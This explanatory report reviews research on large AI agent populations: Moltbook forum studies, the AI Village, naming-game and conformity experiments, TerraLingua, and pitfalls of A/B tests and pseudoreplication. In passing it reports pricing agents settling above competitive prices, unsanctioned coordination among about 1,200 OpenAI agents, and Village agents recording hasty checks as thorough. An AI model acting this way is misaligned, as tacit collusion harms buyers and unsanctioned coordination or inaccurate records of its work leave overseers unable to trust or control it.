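In the pricing experiments, simple programs and language models faced much the same market, so the results give some idea of how large such differences can be. Both ended up charging more than the competitive price. The simple programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there, while the language models took no more than 300, and the price they reached depended partly on the wording of their instructions. Someone who had studied only the simple programs could have predicted that language models would also charge more than the competitive price, but would have had no reason to look at the wording.

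## What have the first large populations of AI agents shown?

Trading programs and Wikipedia's bots left good records, but they could not discuss what they were doing. Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gave researchers a very large population of agents that could. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion and turned against humanity, which made news around the world. Researchers have since analyzed millions of posts to learn how the agents behaved and how much of that behavior was their own.

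### How Moltbook works

Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents post in communities on different topics, vote each other's posts up or down, and reply to posts and to other replies. They can follow each other, and each has a karma score based on the votes it receives. People can read the site, but only agents are supposed to post.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how an agent joins and uses the site. Its owner runs it on OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, with a file that sets out its personality. Moltbook supplies a second file with instructions for using the site and suggested subjects, such as a tricky problem or something the agent did that day to help its human. In a cycle called a heartbeat, which occurs every four hours or more, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and becomes inactive again. Between heartbeats, it can respond if another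 user mentions it, and its owner can tell it to post at any time.

### Eight months of posts

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, from the site's opening to 6 October. About 185,000 agents posted or commented at least once, roughly 12 per cent of the 1.5 million registrations the site reported. The number active in a single week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90 per cent. By October only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day, although the site still received roughly 10,000 posts daily.

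Spam accounts had flooded fewer than 1 per cent of the posts, and those posts held about half of the stored comments. De Marzo and colleagues excluded these posts, which is reasonable for a study of conversation but leaves out a large part of what happened on the site.

The rest looks much like a human forum. Most posts get little attention and a few get an enormous amount, and the same is true of communities. Interest in a post also fades in a regular way. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage by which a post's comments grew in each half-hour, and found that it fell with the post's age t roughly as:

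growth ∝ 1 / t^1.23

At ten hours, a post gains comments at about a seventeenth of the rate at one hour. Earlier research on Twitter found a slightly slower decline, to about a tenth.

Votes behave differently. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, the relationship is:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

Discussions with ten times as many comments get only about 6.2 times as many upvotes, and those with a hundred times as many comments get 38 times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations: that big discussions attract more downvotes, that agents vote for well-known authors, that votes stop arriving before comments do, and that arguments draw replies but not upvotes. None explained the pattern. Downvotes were only 0.31 per cent of votes, and the exponent relating upvotes to comments stayed between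 0.755 and 0.873 however the researchers divided the data. Nobody yet knows why agents comment so much more readily than they upvote.

The similarities may come from Moltbook's design, which was also borrowed from Reddit, rather than from agents in large numbers behaving like people in large numbers. A feed that can rank posts by score will tend to give popular posts more attention, whether its readers are people or agents. The same pattern can also come from different processes. On both sites, deep discussions tend to be narrow and wide ones shallow, in much the same proportion. One process that produces this pattern makes discussions deeper and wider together as comments accumulate. On Moltbook, though, depth hardly grows. The typical larger discussion is three replies deep, and extra comments only make it wider.

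### Did the agents influence one another?

People who spend time in a community usually pick up its habits. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* looked for the same effect among AI agents in roughly the first twelve days of Moltbook. It used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The researchers tested whether votes influenced what agents wrote next. For each run of ten posts by an agent, they picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts than to the low-scoring ones. When they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores, the results were almost identical, so agents did not seem to write more of what others liked. The researchers also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before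 commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

No agent stayed influential either. The accounts that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. When the researchers posted 45 requests for agents to name influential accounts or notable posts, only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

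Twelve days is a short time to look for lasting leaders, and the researchers did not run the same tests on a new human forum, which might not have had any by then. The commenting test included only agents with at least 40 posts, so its sample was unusually prolific. The results are good evidence against rapid, strong influence among the agents, but the tests could easily have missed slow or weak influence.

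In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents for the first month and reached a partly contrary conclusion, that agents respond strongly to upvotes. They calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, and took a share above one half to mean that the reward made the agent post more. However, an agent that posts at a steady pace and gets the most upvotes on the third of its ten posts scores 7/10 even if upvotes have no effect on it. Such cases could have been common if early posts drew the most upvotes, as they might on a site whose audience was about to shrink.

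Their evidence about norms is more persuasive. On 9 February agents published more than 356,000 posts containing instructions for trading a digital token, 96 per cent of that day's total. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the token system in communities unconnected with it, and about a third of these were complaints. In one, an agent objected that there were "zero actual conversations" left. Agents can evidently recognise a breach of local custom and say so, but the number of complaints does not show whether any agent changed its behaviour as a result.

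That flood also changed the figures for the whole site. In the data that ended on 8 February, 81 per cent of posts had at least one comment, while in Feng and colleagues' month of data only 34 per cent did. The earlier researchers had removed posts repeated more than a thousand times, which probably explains some of the difference too. How sociable the agents appear therefore depends a good deal on which days and posts a researcher counts.

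### Whose behaviour was it?

De Marzo and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook could not check whether an agent was acting by itself, or stop someone from registering thousands of agents with a script. According to Li, an unsecured database also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted by looking at their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post will do so at odd moments. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

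CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18 and the second about 1.16. Li read a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of scheduled posting and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked scheduled, 54.8 per cent looked prompted, and the rest were in between.

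The idea is clever, but a heartbeat only makes an agent consider posting. If an agent posts at a random share p of its heartbeats, with no human involved, its CoV will be about:

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at one heartbeat in five would have a CoV of 0.89, which Li would class as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to count as scheduled. The 15.3 per cent figure therefore probably underestimates the share of agents that were running by themselves.

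Li had no accounts for which he knew whether a person was operating them, and the content of posts and owners' details were only very weakly related to timing. His main check used the shutdown after Wiz's discovery, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts.

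Owners had to log their agents in again whether or not those agents ran on a schedule. An early return therefore shows that an owner was paying attention, but not who wrote the posts, because the owner could renew the login and then let the agent run on its schedule. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more often, but that is what the check was meant to establish.

The shutdown also distorts the measure itself. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, adding one 44-hour gap to ten of its ordinary ones raises its CoV from 0 to about 1.5, so under Li's rule it counts as prompted. Li's description of the method doesn't mention removing the gap. Every account that posted both before and soon after the shutdown has such a gap, while accounts that joined later do not. Early returners would therefore tend to look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

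Even the date of the restart is in doubt. Li says the shutdown lasted from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit the 44 hours almost exactly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* counted 19,753 active agents on 2 February, and Li's data include comments from that day. If he measured his six hours from the later date, they covered ordinary traffic a day after the site had returned.

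His paper gives two figures for irregular accounts, 36.9 and 54.8 per cent, because it combines two rounds of analysis. The lower one comes from ten days of data and accounts with at least three posts, and the higher one from fourteen days and accounts with at least five. A longer period gives an account more time to break its routine. An account with three posts also has only two gaps between them, and the CoV of two gaps can't exceed 1 (or about 1.4, with the other common formula for the standard deviation). With five posts there are four gaps, and the limit rises to about 1.7 (or 2). Many accounts in the first round had little or no chance of scoring as irregular, so the increase doesn't mean that more people had begun to prompt their agents.

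The posts that made Moltbook famous were few enough that a handful of people could have written them. Li traced six popular themes, including claims of consciousness and the agents' crustacean religion, "Crustafarianism", to the first account that mentioned each. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly scheduled, but only 26.5 per cent of accounts counted as scheduled in that round of analysis, so four accounts picked at random would include no scheduled one about 29 per cent of the time (0.735⁴). People may have staged the religion, and the announcement that "63 Prophet seats remain" does sound like someone's joke, but the timing data aren't enough to establish whether they did.

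Li also concluded that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, halving in less than one step of conversation. Li based this on text length, which fell from an average of 108 words in the opening post to 19 two replies down in discussions started by an irregular account, and from 113 to 22 in those started by a regular account. Since both fell by about the same amount, the simplest explanation is that replies are shorter than posts.

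Timing cannot reveal the most important kind of human influence, which is what an owner writes in the agent's personality file. If an owner writes "you are a prophet" there, the agent can preach on a regular schedule for months without further human input. Yet owners' descriptions seem to have had little effect on most of what agents wrote. Feng and colleagues compared posts with the descriptions on the posting agents' profiles, using a threshold that 5 per cent of random pairings would pass. Only 5.8 per cent of the real pairings passed it.

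De Marzo and colleagues argue that there were too many interactions for people to have directed each one. That seems right for most of the site, and the overall patterns they describe probably come from software. The number of separate sources of behaviour is less clear. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first ten days he studied, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of each other. One person with a script was probably responsible, in which case counting accounts would have counted one source as four.

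### The AI Village

The AI Village, a much smaller population, avoids some of this confusion. AI Digest, a group that follows what AI systems can do, runs the project, and *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) gives an outside observer's description of it. It began in 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they share a group chat, email and documents. They receive a new goal every one to three weeks, such as opening online shops or reducing global poverty, and are sometimes free to choose their own.

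An agent in the Village takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it must decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. It loses some information each time. An agent may repeat work because its notes left something out, or it may read that it checked a document thoroughly when the check was hasty and its notes no longer mention its doubts. Other agents can then build on the mistake.

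The agents know about this weakness and write a great deal to guard against it, including handoff notes, guides for newcomers and histories of the Village, but they mostly fail to read these documents. They don't direct new agents to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. They can now search the Village's whole history, but this has not solved the problem.

This suggests one reason why agents on Moltbook changed so little. An agent can learn from votes or a conversation only if some record of them lasts until it next writes and it reads that record. This explanation is a guess, because Moltbook's agents ran on different software and their owners could set up their memories as they liked. Researchers could test it by giving some agents better memories than others and seeing whether those agents adapted more.

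Kozobarich calls the Village "closer to a field site" than to a controlled experiment. Observers know what each agent was asked to do and can follow its work for weeks, so they have a much better idea than Moltbook's researchers of why something happened. But there is only one group of 27, and its members, goals and working hours have all changed, so observers can't tell which change made a difference.

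### How close are these cases to a precedent?

Agents in both populations have general competence and language. Moltbook's first difficulty is meeting the condition that members are not human. Its agents were software, but people wrote an unknown share of the most influential material, so a forecast based on that material might predict how people play with a new technology rather than how agents behave.

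Moltbook's agents also probably interacted only in a formal sense. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in about 1 per cent of cases by Li's count and 3 per cent by Feng and colleagues'. Li gives 20 to 30 per cent as typical for human social networks. Agents in the Village interact much more substantively, because they share goals and have to use each other's work.

Neither case had lasting consequences at scale. The Village is tiny. Moltbook was large for a few weeks, but most of what an agent could win or lose there was karma, and the main exception, token trading, appeared mostly as many nearly identical posts. Agents can do more serious things together, since independent reviewers found unsanctioned coordination among about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026. But those agents all belonged to one company, so the case provides little evidence about agents with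 thousands of unrelated owners.

The two populations are more useful for some questions than for others. Someone designing another message board for agents could reasonably expect spam, short conversations and a rapid loss of interest after the launch. But Moltbook provides very little evidence about whether reputation would keep trading agents honest, because its agents had almost nothing to lose by cheating and seldom answered one another.

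## What have experiments on groups of AI agents found?

Moltbook and the AI Village each happened only once. In a laboratory, researchers can start the same group of agents repeatedly and change one thing at a time, and they have done so many times. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of pairs of agents that debate, trios that make moral judgements together and populations of hundreds that pass on culture. But the best-controlled experiments use groups that are small, short-lived or limited to a very simple task.

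### The naming game

One such task is the naming game, which models how a group comes to share a convention, such as a word for a new object, when nobody is in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which Science Advances published in 2025, had groups of language models play it. Each game has four steps:

1. The experimenters' software picks two agents at random.
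2. Each agent chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to its memory, which holds only its last five games.

Each round has as many games as agents, so each agent plays about twice a round. Agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees, and their instructions never mention a group. In the instructions, the experimenters describe a two-player game and ask the model to predict one player's next move, which they then use as the agent's move.

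Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters came to agree on a single letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, they agreed by round 15. Groups of up to 200 also agreed. Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter was better than another.

Two of the four models favoured some letters from the start, which could explain the group's preference, but the other two showed no clear preference on their first move. To find out where the group's preference came from, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and followed Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. In 10,000 first moves it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, a difference from half small enough to be chance. It still showed no clear preference on second moves, but by the third, agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time.

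The preference came from how the model reacted to certain histories. If an agent played M while its partner played Q, then switched to Q and met a partner playing M, Llama 3.1 went back to M in 84.8 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, an unbiased model would go back to Q just as often, but Llama 3.1 did so in only 45.1 per cent of cases. Agents therefore met M slightly more often, had more success with it and kept using it until the whole group did.

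Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a group bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true if individual bias means a preference on the first move, as they measured it. But every agent reacted to its past in a lopsided way, which a test of one agent with an empty memory could not detect.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

The same researchers took groups that already agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always chose the other. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that about 25 per cent of a group must hold out for a new convention before everyone else adopts it. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, one holdout, or 2 per cent, was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any holdouts.

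The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and a shorter memory fills with a new letter sooner. But the range is wide enough to make the human figure a poor guide. It also suggests that a group's agreement is weak evidence of its stability, because two groups can look equally unanimous even when a single dissenting agent would be enough to change one of them.

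### What changes as a group grows

The same three researchers and a fourth, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then asked whether the size of the group matters. They used four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (which they call Qwen) and Meta's Llama 3.1. Groups chose between two words from one of eleven pairs, all with some social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Quadir, who described the work for City St George's, University of London, says the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

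Groups departed from their members' first preferences in three ways:

- **They amplified a preference.** Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose it more often than the agents did alone.
- **They created one.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **They reversed one.** Agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" formed groups that usually settled on "gay".

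The outcome depends on the model as well as the words. Single agents had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" on all four models, but groups favoured "her" on Qwen and Phi-4 and "his" on GPT-4o and Llama.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 59.9 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72.0 per cent, groups of 100 98.1 per cent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck can fill every agent's memory within a few rounds. In a large group, the luck mostly cancels out, so a slight bias in how agents respond decides the result. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, heads will outnumber tails in about 51.5 per cent of sets of three tosses, but in about 98 per cent of sets of 10,001.

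The group size at which the result became certain was two agents for Llama with the pair "short" and "tall", but around ten thousand for Qwen with the pair "Black" and "White". The reversal from "straight" to "gay" in Llama groups appeared only with six agents or more. Large Llama groups were sometimes an exception to the general pattern, as they often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more".

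### Which groups used live models

Running a language model for every agent in the groups of thousands and more would have taken far too much computing, so Flint and colleagues simulated these groups. They first measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every history that an agent could have in its memory. With two words and a memory of five games, there are 1,365 such histories, counting the empty one. The researchers stored the probabilities in a table, and each simulated agent chose its word at random using the probabilities listed for its history. They used this method for their main results, including those for groups of 24.

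Flint and colleagues also ran groups of live models as a check. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, they compared live and calculated runs across a range of group sizes in three cases, two with Phi-4 and one with Llama. They made 50 live runs at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, against 1,000 calculated runs, and the results were close. The largest live groups in the earlier experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues had 200 agents.

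For groups too large to simulate conveniently, Flint and colleagues used an equation for a population of unlimited size:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. The first term removes agents that have just played, since their memories have changed, and the sums add the agents whose memories have just become k. The equation is deterministic, so each starting point leads to only one outcome.

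The starting point matters, though, because in many cases agreement on either word is stable. A huge group that already used the weaker word would keep using it unless something pushed the group far enough from that agreement. Flint and colleagues started every group with empty memories, so their finding that large groups are predictable applies to groups with no earlier conventions, whereas agents that join an existing market will find customs already in place.

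The calculated results are fairly trustworthy within the game, because an agent's memory is the only thing that changes from one move to the next. They also show that tests on a single agent can detect some of the danger. Flint and colleagues predicted what groups would do from the responses of one model at a time, although Quadir writes that no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal what a group of copies will do. They could do this because there were few possible histories to test. With ten words instead of two, there would be about ten billion, and nobody could list every possible history for an agent that reads ordinary messages.

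### Why a small pilot can mislead

A firm would normally test a few agents before deploying many. Suppose it plans to run 1,000 GPT-4o agents and tests three of them on the choice between "White" and "African". The pilot has about a 40 per cent chance of settling on "White", which the full population would almost never do. Repeating the pilot would not help. A thousand three-agent pilots would give a very accurate estimate of how often three agents choose "African", and the firm would wrongly conclude that the full population's outcome was close to a toss-up.

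With Llama, the pilot could also point in the wrong direction. Four agents would tend to favour "straight", but a hundred would settle on "gay". The firm can't rely on a pilot size that worked for another question either, because Llama and Qwen became predictable at very different sizes on different words.

Some extrapolation is still possible, because the stronger word's share of wins grew steadily with group size. A firm that tested groups of 3, 10 and 100 could have seen the trend. Once a group was large enough to be fully predictable, making it larger no longer changed which word won. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on pilots at one small size, but much weaker evidence against relying on a series of pilots that ends with a large one. They also give some support to the earlier worry that agent populations might have thresholds, though only from a word game.

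Flint and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and any agent could meet any other. The bias they measured is the difference between what agents choose alone and what they choose together, not a departure from human values. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups were again more predictable, but the researchers have not yet tested reversals in that version. It is unknown whether price-fixing or deception depends on group size in a similar way.

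### Large groups do not always agree

In another experiment, larger groups were less likely to agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes the work, which Giordano De Marzo, who also studied Moltbook, and his colleagues published in Science Advances. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory and no reward for agreeing. Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, but above a certain size a group became extremely unlikely to reach agreement. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and perhaps 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

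In the naming game, each agent saw one partner at a time and was rewarded for matching it, while De Marzo's agents saw the whole group and received no reward. So growth can make a population more uniform or break it up, depending on how its members communicate, and the number of agents alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

Newer models still follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The tests measured how strongly agents followed the majority and how strongly they favoured one opinion regardless of the others. As groups grew, agents followed the majority about as strongly as before or slightly more, and their own preference tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore probably at least as likely as groups of 50 to settle on an opinion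 that their members would not have chosen alone.

### Towns, video games and artificial worlds

Agents that only choose between words cannot trade, steal or build anything. Other researchers have given agents more to do, though usually with fewer agents or fewer runs. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town, where they maintained believable social patterns as they interacted. The town hardly changed and the agents had fixed roles, so their society had limited room to develop. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as the model for later work.

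*Project Sid* (2024), from the AI developer Altera, used groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and build things. Altera judged the groups by benchmarks from human history. Agents took up specialised roles, followed shared rules and changed them, and spread a religion. Like the language models that avoided price wars, the agents may have been drawing on their training data.

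In *TerraLingua*, Paolo, Warner and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison. Their artificial world is a 50-by-50 grid that starts with 20 agents, all running on the same mid-sized model. Agents use up energy and must find food to replace it. They can give energy to others, steal it, or spend it on producing offspring. They die when they run out of energy or reach the age of 100 steps. They can also leave written notes that other agents can read and change, and the notes can remain after the agents who wrote them die.

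Paolo and colleagues ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. They varied the agents' memory, personalities and instructions, the supply of food, the cost of notes, and whether agents could read notes at all. They measured how long each population survived and how many notes it wrote, and they had Anthropic's Claude models classify the agents' behaviour. The averages for six of the versions were:

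| Version | Steps survived | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.84 |
| Longer memory and plenty of food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Notes that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents told to be creative wrote almost twice as many notes as the standard agents, but they neglected to look for food or reproduce, and their populations barely outlasted the first generation. A small change in instructions changed how long a whole population survived, much as the wording of instructions changed prices in the experiments on language models acting as sellers.

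Paolo and colleagues concluded that shared notes help agents to organise, because groups whose agents could not read the notes divided their work less and split into more separate communities. But these groups also survived longest. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read found it easier to make decisions.

Paolo and colleagues also found more aggression where food was plentiful, and they concluded that abundance alone does not ensure cooperation. But the version with plentiful food also gave agents a longer memory, so comparing it with the standard version can't separate the effects of the two changes. In a fairer comparison, with the longer-memory version that differs only in its food, populations with plenty of food still died out sooner on average, though five runs of each is a very small sample.

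Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the company's own account of TerraLingua, describes some of the more dramatic events. In one run, an agent wrote a note ordering every agent to report to a certain square, and other agents answered with manifestos for freedom. Such a run may contain thousands of notes, but they are not independent evidence, because agents read and copy one another's notes. To learn how often power struggles break out, a researcher has to count runs. If they break out in one run out of five on average, a set of five runs will contain none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

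Cognizant suggests that companies could use worlds like this to test supply chains or marketplaces of agents before building them. The results on group size are a reason for caution, because a world that starts with 20 agents might behave quite differently with 20,000. Running 20,000 live agents for months, many times over, would be extremely expensive, and none of the experiments described here approaches that scale. The table compares four of them with Moltbook.

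| Study | Agents in a group | Duration | Realism | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Mostly 24, up to 200 | Usually about 15 rounds to agree | Very low: choosing a letter | 20 to 40 per model in the main test |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to a million, with the largest groups calculated | Up to 1,000 rounds | Very low: choosing one of two words | 1,000 per case for calculated groups of 24; 20 or 50 per size in live checks |
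| *Project Sid* | 10 to more than 1,000 | Real-time play | Moderate: a video game | Several simulations of different sizes |
| *TerraLingua* | 20 at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | Moderate: food, theft, death and written records | 5 per version |
| Moltbook (not an experiment) | About 185,000 that posted or commented | More than eight months | High: a public website, but with little at stake | 1 |

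## What goes wrong when one population is split into a treated and a control group?

Researchers can't restart a market that a million AI agents already use and change one thing, as they can with a laboratory group. The obvious alternative is to give a random half of the agents a new rule and compare the two halves. Websites routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) describes a successful A/B test as a view of two parallel universes. If a search engine shows half its visitors a new colour scheme, that half behaves as everyone would if everyone had the new colours, and the other half behaves as everyone would if nobody had them.

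A website can test colours by splitting its visitors into two groups because the colours one visitor sees don't affect what another visitor does. But when agents deal with one another, a control agent may spend its day bargaining with treated ones. Statisticians call it interference when treating one unit changes the outcome of another, and the usual comparison of a treated and a control group assumes there is none.

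### How treated agents change the controls

Suppose agents cooperate in 50 per cent of their dealings when nobody has the rule. A random half of them then receive it, and cooperation among them rises by 10 points to 60 per cent. The controls now meet more reliable partners, so they cooperate more too, and their rate rises by 4 points to 54 per cent. The comparison gives:

60 − 54 = 6 points

The rule raised cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent among the agents that had it, but the researcher would report a rise of 6 points instead of 10, because cooperation in the control group had also risen, to 54 per cent. Even ten million agents would only make the estimate of 6 more precise. Neither group still behaves as agents did before the rule, so the researcher can't get the 50 per cent baseline from either.

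A regulator who might impose the rule on everyone needs to know how much cooperation would change if every agent had it. During the trial, about half of a treated agent's partners lacked the rule. If all of them had it, cooperation might reach 65 per cent, a gain of 15 points, or it might stay near 60. No agent in the trial had only treated partners, so we can't tell from it which would happen.

Interference can also make a useless change look valuable. Suppose shops offer a fixed number of discounts, and half of all shopping agents learn to ask for them first. Each treated household saves £10 a month more than before and each control household saves £10 less, so the comparison shows a benefit of £20. If every agent learned to ask first, the same number of households would get the discounts, and the average household would save no more than before.

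Researchers can limit the problem by treating very few agents. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper about clinical trials, notes that researchers can defend the assumption of no interference even for an infectious disease if they enrol only a small fraction of the people at risk. Similarly, a thousand treated agents among ten million would hardly affect the controls. An owner could learn from the result what she stands to gain by adopting the rule while almost nobody else has it, but the regulator could not learn what happens when everybody adopts it.

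### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand observations

Researchers could instead keep the two groups apart, for example by putting 1,000 agents with the rule on one trading platform and 1,000 without it on another. This removes most of the interference. But agents on the same platform share customers, customs and chance events, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each extra agent adds less information than an independent one would.

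The correlation ρ measures how alike they are. It is the share of all the variation in outcomes that lies between groups and not among members of the same group. For groups of m agents:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of agents / design effect

With 1,000 agents in one group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The thousand agents therefore carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding agents to the same platform achieves almost nothing, because the effective sample size of a single group can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. Spreading the same agents over more groups helps a great deal:

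| Groups | Agents in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |

Copies of one model that read one another's messages may well be more alike than this. If ρ were 0.5, a single group of 1,000 would provide about as much information as two independent agents.

Even an effective sample size of 10 overstates how much information the experiment with two platforms provides. The value of ρ has to come from outside the experiment, since a single group gives no information about how much groups differ. If the platform with the rule is more cooperative, it might have been more cooperative without the rule. Every agent with the rule is on one platform and every agent without it is on the other, so no calculation can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the platform.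 Statisticians usually recommend at least four groups on each side.

For decades, ecologists made the mistake of treating several samples from one place as independent repeats of a treatment. Hurlbert (1984) called this pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, and gives the example of an ecologist who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in one metre of water than in ten. The ecologist leaves eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a statistical test finds a clear difference. The test is good evidence that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

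Hurlbert (1984) examined 176 ecological field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, for pseudoreplication, which includes treating individuals from one population as if they were independent replicates. He found it in 48 of them, which was 27 per cent of all the experiments and 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests. It was most common where experiments were hardest to carry out, affecting half of the studies of small mammals but only a tenth of those of freshwater plankton. Researchers who study AI agents are likely to be tempted to make the same mistake, because adding a thousand agents to an existing platform costs far less than setting up another platform.

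Repeating the treatment is not enough if the treated units are all grouped together. Hurlbert imagines eight tanks of plankton in a row, with a pesticide in the four on the left and none in the four on the right. If somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the right-hand end for an afternoon, the fumes could harm the untreated plankton and make the pesticide look beneficial. Treated and untreated tanks should therefore alternate or at least be mixed. Random assignment usually mixes them, but with eight tanks it puts all the treated ones at one end about 3 per cent of the time. Hurlbert advised rejecting such an arrangement and drawing again.

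Schank's *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* argues that this criticism rests on misunderstandings of randomisation, statistical independence and hypothesis testing. Hurlbert himself later pointed to some kinds of experiment in which researchers can validly test a treatment without repeating it. A good statistical model can allow for correlation among agents on the same platform, but it needs some information about how much platforms differ, which an experiment with one treated platform and one control platform doesn't provide.

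### A trial with mosquitoes

A trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, dealt with both problems at once, in a non-human population that spreads by itself. *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes carry dengue, a viral disease, but are much less able to transmit the virus when infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in other insects. Females pass the bacterium to their young, and when infected and wild mosquitoes mate, only infected offspring survive. Releasing infected mosquitoes for a few months can therefore spread the bacterium to almost the whole local population, where it stays without further releases.

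An earlier study in the same city compared one treated area with one untreated area on the opposite side of town. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* reports that, in the two years after the mosquito releases, the treated area had 26 hospital cases per 100,000 people a year and the untreated area had 79. Records from before the releases made the comparison more convincing. But although 99,000 people lived in the two areas, they counted as only two units for testing the mosquitoes.

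*Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in 26 square kilometres of continuous city with about 312,000 residents. The researchers divided the city into 24 areas of roughly one square kilometre and released the mosquitoes in twelve of them. There was no room for empty zones between the areas, so the researchers drew the borders along rivers, roads and non-residential land where they could, to slow the mosquitoes' movement between areas.

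With only 24 areas, a simple random draw could easily have put most of the poorer or more dengue-prone ones on the same side. Anders, Indriani and colleagues (2018), in *The AWED trial (Applying Wolbachia to Eliminate Dengue)*, explain how the team avoided this:

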